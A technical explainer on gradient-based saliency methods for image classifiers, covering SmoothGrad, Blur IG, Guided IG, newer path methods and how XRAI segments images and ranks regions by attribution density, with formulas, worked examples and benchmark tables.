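In their 2021 paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared maps with human annotations of the object, using a score (AUC) for how often a random pixel inside the annotation outranks one outside. Guessing gives 0.5. On ImageNet photographs classified by an Inception network, IG scored 0.655, the plain gradient 0.634, and an edge detector that did not use the network 0.610. On Open Images, another photograph collection, the edge detector scored 0.606, above both IG (0.557) and the gradient (0.505). These scores measure plausibility, but they show that a map can match the object fairly well without any information from the model.

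### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad applies the remedy from the sine example to an image. It makes $n$ copies of the photograph, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, computes a map $M_c$ for every copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The procedure also works with IG maps. In the two-pixel ripple example, enough copies would bring the attributions from 11 and −10 to values close to 1 and 0.

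A smoothed map can look clean even when it averages too few copies to be accurate. In the one-dimensional example, 50 samples leave a typical error of about 1 in a gradient whose true average is 1. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 5,000 samples. Real networks may be less extreme, but the computation adds up quickly, since 50 copies with 50 IG steps each require 2,500 gradients.

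The evidence in the 2017 paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient, especially when the object stood against a uniform background. They also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

SmoothGrad can add noise of its own by pushing pixels outside the valid range. For instance, a black pixel falls below the minimum value in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024), which adapts the sampling to avoid this, estimates that about 12.6% of the values SmoothGrad samples are out of range.

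### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, changed the path. Blur IG starts with the photograph blurred until nothing is recognisable and sharpens it step by step. At each step it multiplies the gradient by how much the pixel has just changed, and adds up the products. With $L_\alpha$ for the photograph at blur level $\alpha$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

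$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The argument for a path of increasing Gaussian blur is that moving away from the photograph should only destroy information. A path to random noise creates new bright and dark spots, and the network may respond to them. Gaussian blur never strengthens an existing spot or creates a new one, and under a few further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, it is the only filter with this property. Blurring also removes the need to choose a baseline colour, though the analyst must still choose the strongest blur.

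Xu and colleagues tested whether the images on the path look more natural to a network by recording the last wrong label the network gave before settling on the right one. For lemons, this was most often "ping-pong ball". Across 100 classes, the wrong labels were closer to the right one in a hierarchy of concepts than with IG from a random baseline (an average of 8.59 steps against 9.17), but the difference was barely statistically significant.

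A single example in the paper is more convincing. For a container correctly classified as "eggnog", Blur IG marked the packaging label, whereas IG and Grad-CAM marked the top. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label did matter. Because Blur IG sharpens the image in stages, it can also show at what level of detail a network recognises something. A steel arch bridge got most of its attribution while the image was still quite blurred, but a Maltese dog did so only near the end, when the image was almost sharp.

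The method is biased towards shape. Like IG with a blurred baseline, it tends to give little attribution to the interior of a uniform area such as snow.

### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed Guided IG in 2021 to keep the path away from steep gradients. It starts at the baseline and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient for the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final value, select the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
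3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph, and add each one's gradient times its change to its attribution.

Guided IG changes pixels with steep gradients later, ideally once those gradients have become smaller. Its attributions still satisfy completeness. The path depends on the network, so the steps for one image must run in sequence, whereas IG can run them in parallel. The path can also stray far from IG's straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues add anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through.

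"Guided Integrated Gradients" compares its method, Guided IG, with integrated gradients (IG) on paths that run from a photograph through random images and back. It argues that each pixel's total attribution for the round trip should be zero, so any other value is error. On an Inception network, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of IG's. But the error was not scaled by the size of the attributions, so a method that produces smaller numbers would also score well, and Guided IG is designed to follow small gradients.

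The table shows the 2021 paper's scores for agreement with human annotations. All the methods use a black baseline except the edge detector, the gradient and Blur IG, which don't need a baseline. For the retina images, the classifier is a network that grades diabetic eye disease.

| Map | ImageNet photographs | Retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
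| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |

SmoothGrad gives the largest gain on photographs but a large loss on retinal images. Retinal lesions can be tiny and scattered, so attributions that look like noise may mark real lesions. Guided IG without anchors also fails on retinal images, but with 20 anchors it outperforms plain IG on both kinds of image.

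### Path methods from 2025 and 2026

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also look for a path that avoids steep gradients. They define a path's length by how much the model's output changes along it, and look for the shortest path, called a geodesic. For images, they approximate it by starting with a straight line and pushing its points away from steep gradients. A curved path can change a black pixel's value and then return it to black, so black objects can receive attribution even with a black baseline.

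On 100 photographs, masking the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest lowered the class score more than masking those that IG ranked highest. On a summary measure of this effect, Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21 and random pixels 0.16. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, compared with a second for IG.

Salek and Enguehard also propose a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the score. It would rule out results like 11 and −10. A simple function contradicts their theorem that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, but the score changes by 1. The axiom is also undesirable for images because it forbids mixing positive and negative attributions, so the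 dog in the cat-and-dog photograph could not receive its attribution of −0.4.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between photograph and baseline into simple patterns, then adds them to the baseline, strongest first. The strongest patterns tend to be large shapes, while fine texture and noise come last. The additions overlap to keep the path smooth. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the method scored 0.342 on a measure that combines insertion and deletion tests (which restore or remove pixels in order of attribution), compared with 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for IG. It took about 16% more computing time than IG. The paper proves that its path gives the best approximation of the image for a given number of patterns, but notes that this does not guarantee faithful attributions.

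*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the network's predictions to define the path. It alters the photograph so that the predicted scores move gradually towards being equal for all classes, with a penalty on rough changes. In a comparison with ten existing methods on six networks, FRInGe had the best average on five of the networks in an insertion test that also considers the size of the attributions. In the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, Blur IG led the ten existing methods, perhaps because those tests blur the image much as Blur IG does. Any test that alters images in the same way as a method may favour that method.

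In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average IG over baselines drawn from the straight path. They prove that, with uniform sampling, this cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third. However, it also amounts to weighting each gradient by how far along the path it lies, which halves the attribution when the gradient is constant. In that case, the variance relative to the squared attribution rises by a third. The weights also favour the end of the path near the photograph, the part that Split IG discards.

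The main comparisons for Geodesic IG, Spectral IG and FRInGe used only convolutional networks, so it's unclear how much these methods help with vision transformers, whose gradients are erratic for additional reasons.

### Is the noise in the map or in the model?

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged from the start that noisy maps might be accurate, since a network could base its decisions on scattered pixels that look random to people. In the sine example, too, the gradient of 11 is correct, and the function itself is irregular.

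Work on adversarial training suggests that much of the noise comes from the model. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier fail. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data to make the network robust to them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the plain gradients of networks trained this way followed edges and other features that people find relevant, while those of ordinary networks looked noisy. Both sets of maps used plain gradients, so the difference must come from the networks.

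Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found a similar effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the image. This result is not fully independent evidence, because averaging a score over noisy copies also averages its gradient. Part of the effect may therefore come from the same averaging that SmoothGrad does.

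Clean gradients don't require much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found them after mild adversarial training, with accuracy close to that of ordinary models. But *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that excessively robust models lost both accuracy and alignment with human perception.

According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing explanation for the clean maps of robust networks is that these networks learn features closer to those of human vision. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that the claims about human alignment rest mostly on visualisations. Even if the explanation is right, a robust network's clean map doesn't show that the specks in an ordinary network's map are meaningless, because it describes a different network.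 The specks may be signs of the weakness that adversarial training removes.

In Split IG, discarding the gradients from the flat part of the path improved the ranking of pixels. If the specks those gradients produce reflected what the network used, discarding them should have made the ranking worse. This one source of noise therefore seems to be largely an artefact of the path.

When the class score varies rapidly, whether the raw or smoothed gradient is more useful depends on the size of the change the analyst cares about. In the sine example, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.001 raises the output by about 0.009, which the steep raw gradient predicts well. Raising $x$ by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, give or take 0.02, and only the smoothed gradient predicts that. SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy copies of the image. That function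 is a better guide to whether the snow as a whole matters to the wolf classifier. However, a smoothed map would hide the possibility that a change too small to see could flip the classification, so the raw gradient is better for checking this.

Xu and colleagues make a related objection to XRAI, whose segments come from an algorithm that uses no information about the model. They argue that grouping attributions by these segments makes the map more visually coherent but less faithful.

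## How XRAI turns pixel scores into ranked regions

XRAI, short for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals", divides an image by colour with a segmentation algorithm that doesn't use the classifier. It separately scores the pixels with integrated gradients (IG). XRAI then builds a mask by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution density, which is the sum of the segment's pixel attributions divided by its area. It ranks the segments by the order in which it adds them.

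The classifier therefore affects how the regions rank but not where their borders lie, and Xu and colleagues objected to this. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the regions often match what people would pick out as objects, although the algorithm is not explicitly designed to achieve this.

### Cutting up the image

The segments come from a method that Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004. It starts with every pixel as its own region and goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels, from the smallest colour difference to the largest. When a pair with difference $w$ connects two regions $C_1$ and $C_2$, the algorithm merges them if

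$$w \le \min\left(\mathrm{Int}(C_1) + \frac{k}{|C_1|},\ \mathrm{Int}(C_2) + \frac{k}{|C_2|}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Int}(C)$ is the largest difference the algorithm has already merged across inside a region, $|C|$ is the region's number of pixels, and $k$ is the scale parameter. Fur varies a lot, so a patch of fur can merge with a neighbour that a patch of snow could not. The scale parameter matters most while regions are small. With brightness running from 0 to 255, a perfectly even region of 100 pixels can merge across a difference of 0.5 if $k$ is 50, and of 12 if $k$ is 1,200. Larger values therefore give larger segments, but they don't impose a minimum size. O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data*, a chapter for practitioners, explains that a small segment can survive a large $k$ if it contrasts strongly with its surroundings, as a black nose does in pale fur.

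Kapishnikov and colleagues didn't want the result to depend on one setting, so they segment the image six times, with $k$ at 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. Each run covers the whole image, so the segments' total area is six times that of the image. The husky's nose might be its own segment at the finest scale, part of the muzzle at a middle one and part of the whole head at the coarsest. All of these segments are candidates in the ranking.

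XRAI then ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels and dilates the rest by 5 pixels, extending them that far in every direction. The dilation is meant to include each segment's own edge, because segment borders usually run along edges in the image and the attributions on either side of a thin edge often belong together.

Dilation expands a patch of 4 by 5 pixels to about 200 pixels, or 0.4% of a 224 by 224 image, so XRAI can't outline anything much finer than that. It also makes neighbouring segments overlap in a band about 10 pixels wide, and the whole band goes to whichever segment is added to the mask first. If the snow ranks first in the husky photograph, its region includes a strip along the dog's edge, and the dog's outline may account for part of the region's density.

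### Adding segments by density

For the pixel map, XRAI computes IG from a black and a white baseline image, so that neither very dark nor very bright pixels drop out. If $F$ is the class score, averaging the two maps gives attributions $A_i$ with the total

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - \frac{F(\text{black}) + F(\text{white})}{2}$$

The paper's pseudocode (Algorithm 1) uses one attribution per pixel, so an implementation must first combine the three colour channels. Adding the signed values preserves the total described above, but taking the largest of the three can raise or lower a region's density.

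The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty mask $M$ and an empty list $T$.
2. For every segment $s$ still in the pool, compute the density of the pixels that it would add to the mask:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

3. Take the segment with the highest $g_s$ out of the pool, add it to the mask, and append a copy of the new mask to the list.
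4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mask covers the image or the pool is empty.

A segment that already lies entirely inside the mask adds no pixels, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and the code has to skip it.

If the segments didn't overlap, the mask at every step would have the highest total attribution of any set of segments with the same combined area. When segments overlap, this isn't guaranteed, because the best choice at one step may lead to a worse mask later.

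### A 100-pixel example

An example image has 100 pixels and four segments. Segment A, a bird's beak, has an area of 10 pixels, and its attributions sum to 0.30. Segment B, the whole bird including the beak, has an area of 40 and a sum of 0.60. Segment C, a stretch of background, has an area of 40 and a sum of 0.05. Segment D, another piece of background, has an area of 20. It has one spike of +0.08, one of −0.09, and zeros elsewhere, so its sum is −0.01.

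The mask starts empty, and the densities are 0.030 for A (the beak), 0.015 for B (the bird), 0.00125 for C and −0.0005 for D. XRAI adds the beak first because it has the highest density. The bird then has only 30 pixels left to add, with a sum of 0.30, so its density falls to 0.010. That is still the highest of the remaining regions, so XRAI adds the bird next, followed by C and then D.

| Segment added | New pixels | Sum over new pixels | Density of new pixels | Total area of mask | Total sum in mask |
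|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (beak) | 10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 10 | 0.30 |
| B (rest of the bird) | 30 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 40 | 0.60 |
| C | 40 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 80 | 0.65 |
| D | 20 | −0.01 | −0.0005 | 100 | 0.64 |

The two spikes in D would stand out most in a pixel map, since the beak's pixels average only 0.03, but D ranks last in the region map. Kapishnikov and colleagues later described reducing the effect of outliers as the purpose of aggregating within segments.

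This only works if the attributions keep their signs and both spikes fall in the same segment. With absolute values, D's density would be 0.17 / 20 = 0.0085, and D would overtake C if C's attributions are all positive. If a finer segmentation split D in half with one spike on each side, the positive half would have a density of 0.008 and would also enter ahead of C. Cancellation can also hide a real feature. In the eye-disease network Sundararajan and colleagues examined, lesions had negative attributions inside and positive ones around the rim, so a segment containing a whole lesion could have a density near zero.

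Algorithm 1 ranks by density, so a small segment with high attributions goes first. In this example, ranking by sum would instead put the whole bird (0.60) above the beak (0.30). O'Reilly describes XRAI as if it ranked by sum, saying that it adds up the attributions within each segment, and expects a small segment such as a cockatoo's eye to rank below the body even if its pixels have high attributions.

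A large region can therefore contribute most of the score and still not rank first. Suppose the snow behind the husky covers 25,000 pixels and has a total attribution of 0.50 for "wolf", while a tuft of dry grass covers 400 pixels and has a total of 0.02. The grass ranks first because its density is 0.00005 and the snow's is 0.00002, although the snow accounts for 25 times as much of the score. An analyst looking for spurious background cues should multiply each region's density by its area before concluding that the top region matters most.

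Density is also noisier for small segments. If every pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.0022 for 20 pixels, 0.0007 for 200 and 0.0002 for 2,000. Among hundreds of small segments, one may rank first partly by chance. The 20-pixel limit and the dilation both reduce this noise.

### From the list of masks to a heatmap

Algorithm 1 outputs the list $T$, in which every mask contains the one before it. In the example, the masks cover 10, 40, 80 and 100 pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues show such a sequence for a photograph of two goldfinches. The mask covering 3% of the image contains one bird, and the mask covering 10% contains both. For a leopard, the masks first build up the face, which is already enough for a correct classification, and then add the body and the surroundings.

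XRAI turns the list into a heatmap by giving each pixel the density that its group of new pixels had when it entered the mask. The 10 pixels of the beak get 0.030 each, the other 30 pixels of the bird get 0.010, and so on. The values still sum to 0.64 over the image, the same total as the pixel map, because XRAI only spreads the attributions evenly within each group.

Because the loop runs until the selected regions cover the whole image, the heatmap also ranks regions that count against the class. An analyst who wants only the supporting evidence can stop when the density reaches zero, which happens after region C in the example.

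Software often shows only the top of the ranking, which can be misleading because all pixels in a region have the same value. In its example notebook, PAIR displays the "top 30%" of an image by keeping pixels whose value is strictly above the 70th percentile. In the 100-pixel example, the 70th percentile is 0.010, the value of every pixel in the bird's body. None of those pixels is above the threshold, so the "top 30%" contains only the beak, which is 10% of the image. The error is usually smaller in real photographs because they have many more regions, but a large region that spans the threshold will still be left out entirely. O'Reilly's version of the code mistakenly uses the 60th percentile under the same "Top 30%" label.

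Rescaling can hide the signs as well. The Python package histox, which is for pathology images, sets the lowest value in an XRAI map to 0 and the 99th percentile to 1. D would appear as 0 and C as about 0.06, and the viewer couldn't tell that D counted slightly against the class and C slightly for it.

### Scoring the new pixels or the whole mask

Algorithm 1 scores a segment by the density of the new pixels it would add to the mask, $s \setminus M$. A footnote gives an alternative, which is to use the density of the entire mask after the addition, $s \cup M$. Kapishnikov and colleagues report their results for the alternative, so their benchmark scores come from a slightly different algorithm than the one in the pseudocode.

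The two versions can rank regions differently. In the example, both add the beak first and then the rest of the bird, which makes a mask of 40 pixels with an attribution sum of 0.60. Adding C would give 0.65 over 80 pixels, a density of 0.0081. Adding D would give 0.59 over 60 pixels, a density of 0.0098. The union version therefore adds D before C, even though C's attributions have a positive sum and D's have a negative one.

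This happens because the density of the enlarged mask is an average of the old and new densities, weighted by area:

$$d_{M \cup s} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(M)\, d_M + \mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)\, d_{s \setminus M}}{\mathrm{area}(M) + \mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

Once the mask contains the regions with the highest attribution per pixel, adding almost any other segment lowers its average, and a small segment lowers it less than a large one. From then on, the union version favours small segments almost regardless of what they contain. This affects the top of the ranking least, so the choice of version matters more to a practitioner who wants to know whether the background ranked second or fifth than to one who looks only at the top region.

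The footnote adds that scoring the new pixels can produce better results, and refers to the open-source implementation for details. This suggests that the released code scores the new pixels, as the pseudocode does. If so, the library's method differs somewhat from the one used for the published scores, and may be better.

### The argument from completeness

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify the ranking with completeness. They reason that a region that supports the class should have a high positive sum, an irrelevant region a sum near zero, and a region with a competing class a negative sum. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, adding the dog lowers the "cat" score from 1.0 to 0.6, so the dog's region would have a sum of −0.4 and rank last for "cat".

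Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, which is about 0.6 here. Attributions of 1.0 for the cat and −0.4 for the dog satisfy it, but so do 0.6 and 0. The effect of each animal also depends on which is added first. If the dog goes into the empty image first, the "cat" score stays near 0, so the dog's effect is about 0 instead of −0.4. Adding the cat then raises the score to 0.6.

The simple function $f = c\,(1 - 0.4\,d)$ fits these figures, where $c$ and $d$ run from 0 (the animal is absent) to 1 (it is fully visible). From a baseline with neither animal, IG gives the cat 0.8 and the dog −0.2. Each value averages the effect of adding that animal first and the effect of adding it second. Adding the dog changes the score by 0 if the cat is absent and by −0.4 if the cat is fully visible, so −0.2 isn't the effect of adding the dog to a picture of the cat. The ranking still matches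 what Kapishnikov and colleagues expect, as did the signs in their actual photograph.

In other functions, the sum doesn't correspond to the effect of adding a region at all. Let the score be the product of two regions,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

with both at 1 in the photograph and at 0 in the baseline. The gradient for the first region is $x_2$, which averages 0.5 along the path, so IG gives each region 0.5. Yet adding either region alone leaves the score at 0, and removing either from the complete image costs the full 1. If the classifier had learned that wolves are grey animals on snow, and neither the fur nor the snow counted for anything by itself, this would be the result.

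Now take a score for which either region is enough:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

IG again gives each region 0.5, but this time adding either region alone raises the score to 1, and removing either one doesn't change the score. The region map looks the same in both cases, but covering the snow would eliminate the "wolf" prediction only in the first.

What a region's sum does measure is how much its pixels move the score while the whole image fades in from the baseline at once. For a region $R$,

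$$\sum_{i \in R} \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in R} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

When $R$ is the entire image, this is an ordinary line integral, as Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* points out, and its value depends only on the two end points. When $R$ is only part of the image, the value also depends on the path. In the product example, a path that brings in all of the first region and then the second gives them 0 and 1 instead of 0.5 each.

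The paper refers to completeness as Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-$n$ requires the attributions of any $n$ inputs to add up to the change in the output when those $n$ inputs are removed, and completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of inputs, $N$. To justify ranking regions by the effect of removing them, IG would need to satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for smaller groups too, but the product example shows that it can fail even for a single input.

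The argument is exact when the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each region. The gradient within a region then depends only on that region, and the region's attributions add up to the effect of adding it, whatever the order in which regions are added. Interactions between pixels in the same region do not cause errors. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the product lie in one segment, the segment's attributions sum to 1, which is correct. Grouping pixels therefore solves part of the problem with pixel maps, but errors from interactions between regions remain. These interactions are unlikely to be negligible in a deep network, especially in a softmax score, where evidence for one class lowers the scores of the others.

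The paper's other support for regions is a simulation with two-pixel images, in which IG's attributions for single pixels varied widely but always had the correct sum. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two pixels make up the whole image, so completeness guarantees the sum. A region in a photograph is only part of the image, so its sum has no such guarantee. The same problem arises with the earlier ripple function, for which IG gives two pixels 11 and −10. If both pixels are in one segment, their sum is a sensible 1, but if a segment border separates them, the two regions get absurd scores.

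The ranking can still be useful, but a region's sum is a kind of average over the images along the path, not the effect of removing the region from the photograph.

The cat and dog argument also assumes a softmax score, since the "cat" logit may not depend on the dog at all. PAIR's example notebook attributes a logit, so if it is adapted to a photograph with two kinds of animal, the attributions for one animal's logit may not have a negative sum over the other animal.

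### Running time and settings

IG accounts for most of the classifier's computing time. The open-source library uses 100 steps by default, according to O'Reilly, so two baselines require 200 gradients per image. The four random baselines that Kapishnikov and colleagues also tried would require 400. The number of gradients doesn't depend on the number of segments. This is an advantage over LIME, which must run the classifier on many altered copies of the image, and O'Reilly lists it among the reasons to choose XRAI.

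Segmentation needs no gradients, and the time for each run grows only slightly faster than the number of pixels ($n \log n$). The loop takes more computation because it rescores every remaining segment after each addition. If there are 300 segments and the loop has to add them all, it computes 300 + 299 + … + 1 = 45,150 densities.

PAIR's notebook runs this full version by default and also offers a "fast" mode, labeled approximate. One shortcut is to compute each segment's density once and sort the list, which reduces the number of density calculations from 45,150 to 300. Google Cloud's summary of XRAI describes region selection in much the same way. However, overlaps between segments distort the resulting order. In the 100-pixel example, the whole bird starts with a density of 0.015, but a third of that is due to the beak. A single sort would put the bird ahead of another segment with a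 density of 0.012. The full loop would put the bird behind that segment, because without the beak the bird's density is only 0.010. Both methods choose the same first region, so the shortcut is harmless for a quick look at the top region.

With two baselines, it is better to use completeness to check the number of steps for each map separately, because errors of +0.04 in one map and −0.04 in the other would cancel in the average. The check also has to come before any step that discards signs.

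Google's cloud service can combine XRAI with SmoothGrad. Its documentation is unclear about which baselines XRAI uses. The introduction describes XRAI as using both black and white baselines, but the reference page presents the optional blurred baseline as a replacement for a single black one. An advice page recommends specifying two baselines to improve results. Setting both baselines explicitly is safest.

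Google recommends XRAI for natural images, especially scenes with several objects, and plain IG for low-contrast images such as X-rays. The *xraiAttribution property* page on pub.dev also advises against XRAI for photographs from laboratories, production lines and quality-control cameras. None of these pages supports the advice with an experiment, but it fits how the algorithm works. Segmentation by colour needs visible borders, and a defect in an X-ray or a machined part may be faint, or smaller than the 200 or so pixels of the smallest dilated segment. Even so, histox offers both the full and fast forms of XRAI for tissue slides. Its function for computing all maps at once leaves XRAI out, so users have to request it explicitly.

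### Availability

The PAIR saliency library contains the reference implementation of XRAI. Its core works with any machine-learning framework, because the user supplies a function that takes a batch of images and returns the gradients. The library installs with one command, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and change the code. PAIR states that the library is not an official Google product.

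The project is no longer active. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the repository as archived in June 2025, with its last change on 20 March 2024. An archived repository is read-only, so people can still download and copy the code, but nobody will fix bugs there or update it for new versions of the packages it depends on. Other projects have built on the library or offer their own versions. histox supports TensorFlow and PyTorch and calls the library from both, while *Saliency Methods*, by the developer hummat, provides XRAI for the image models in PyTorch's torchvision.

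Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, the commercial service that includes XRAI, on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. It suggests the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME as alternatives, but neither directly replaces XRAI, since both estimate contributions by altering the input and don't sum integrated gradients over segments. Customers who want the same kind of map will have to run the archived library themselves or write their own version. Algorithm 1 and the six scale values are most of what they need to write one.

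## Choosing how the image is divided

XRAI can rank only the segments in its pool. If no segment separates a husky's white chest from the snow behind it, the two get a single score, even if their pixel attributions differ greatly. The way an algorithm divides the image can therefore change which region ranks first.

### Four ways to cut up an image

The graph method that XRAI uses joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It preserves detail in even areas and ignores it in busy ones, as Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher noted in *Image Segmentation Using Local Variation* (1998), which describes an early version. For example, a pebble may get its own segment on snow but not on gravel. The segments follow edges closely and vary greatly in size and shape. The user can set a scale but not the number of segments. Two regions can merge if just one pair of neighbouring pixels between them is similar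 enough, so a single faint stretch in an outline can merge an object with its background.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2010) introduced in *SLIC Superpixels*, groups pixels by both colour and position. It spreads $K$ centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

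$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2}, \qquad w_s = \sqrt{N/K}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels, and $N$ the number of pixels in the image. For 300 segments in a 224 by 224 photograph, $w_s$ is about 12.9. Suppose a pixel of fur lies 10 pixels from a centre of the same colour and 3 pixels from a centre on the snow, whose colour differs by 20. With the usual $w_c$ of 10, the distances are 0.77 and 2.01, so the pixel joins the fur. With a $w_c$ of 40, the distance to the snow centre falls to 0.55 and the pixel joins the snow. SLIC segments are compact and similar in size, which means that it also cuts a perfectly even stretch of snow into pieces.

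A fixed grid divides the image without regard to its content. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a 7 by 7 grid gives squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, is a neural network trained to outline objects. Given a grid of points over the image, it can produce masks for whatever lies at each point. The masks often match things people have names for, but they overlap, sit inside one another (a wheel within a car) and leave gaps, so they need cleaning up before they can be used as segments.

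Segments that follow colour borders seem to work better on photographs than arbitrary ones. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared over 300 combinations of segmentation, masking and scoring on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. They masked each image twice, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and took the difference between the network's average scores. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC segments raised this difference by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points for four scoring formulas, while the formulas differed from each other by at most 1.2 points on the grid. All the methods they tested score segments by masking them, so the result may not fully apply to XRAI, which sums gradients.

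### Where colour borders mislead

A classifier has no particular reason to rely on areas of uniform colour. If the feature it uses is smaller than the segment around it, the segment's density will be lower than the feature's. For example, a logo of 200 pixels might have a total attribution of 0.40 and lie inside a segment of 2,000 pixels whose other attributions are zero. The logo's density is 0.002, but the segment's is only 0.0002, so a 400-pixel patch with a total of 0.16, and therefore a density of 0.0004, would rank above the segment.

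Segments that follow colour borders can also suggest distinctions that the network doesn't make. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows a photograph of a person beside a car, from a dataset that has no class for people. SLIC and the graph method both outline parts of the person, and the graph method also outlines the car's door handle. A viewer could assume that the network distinguishes these parts.

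XRAI's six scales and its dilation offer some protection against missed borders, since a border missing at one scale may appear at another. But Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2021) object in *SWAG* that neither takes account of how the network interprets the image. Adding scales won't separate a feature from its surroundings if there is no colour border between them at any scale.

### Adding gradients to SLIC

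SWAG (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients) cuts the image into about 300 SLIC segments and gives each the average of its pixel scores. The scores come from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through each ReLU layer. To let the network influence the borders as well, Hartley and colleagues add a third term to the SLIC distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

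Here $d_g$ is the difference between the pixel's gradient score and the centre's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two pixels of the same shade of white can now fall into different segments if the network is sensitive to one and not the other. Another version uses only gradient and position, without the colour term.

Two tests compared the maps. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest attribution score, and tracks the class score. The retraining test removes the top-scoring pixels from all the images and trains the network again. The table gives the area under each curve, and lower is better. The deletion results are for ImageNet, and the retraining results are for ResNet50 on datasets of birds and dogs.

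| Map | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Retraining, birds | Retraining, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from image centre | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.284 | 0.393 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | not run | not run |
| SWAG, colour borders | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.173 | 0.320 |
| SWAG, colour and gradient | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.172 | 0.319 |
| SWAG, gradient only | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.179 | 0.324 |
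| Guided backpropagation (pixel map) | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.231 | 0.435 |

The gradient-only version of SWAG beat XRAI in the deletion test on all eight combinations of four datasets and two networks, and the version with ordinary colour borders did so on seven. XRAI took about 31 seconds per image, against 0.2 seconds or less for SWAG. XRAI was too slow for the retraining test, which requires maps for whole datasets, so the evidence that SWAG is more faithful than XRAI comes only from the deletion test.

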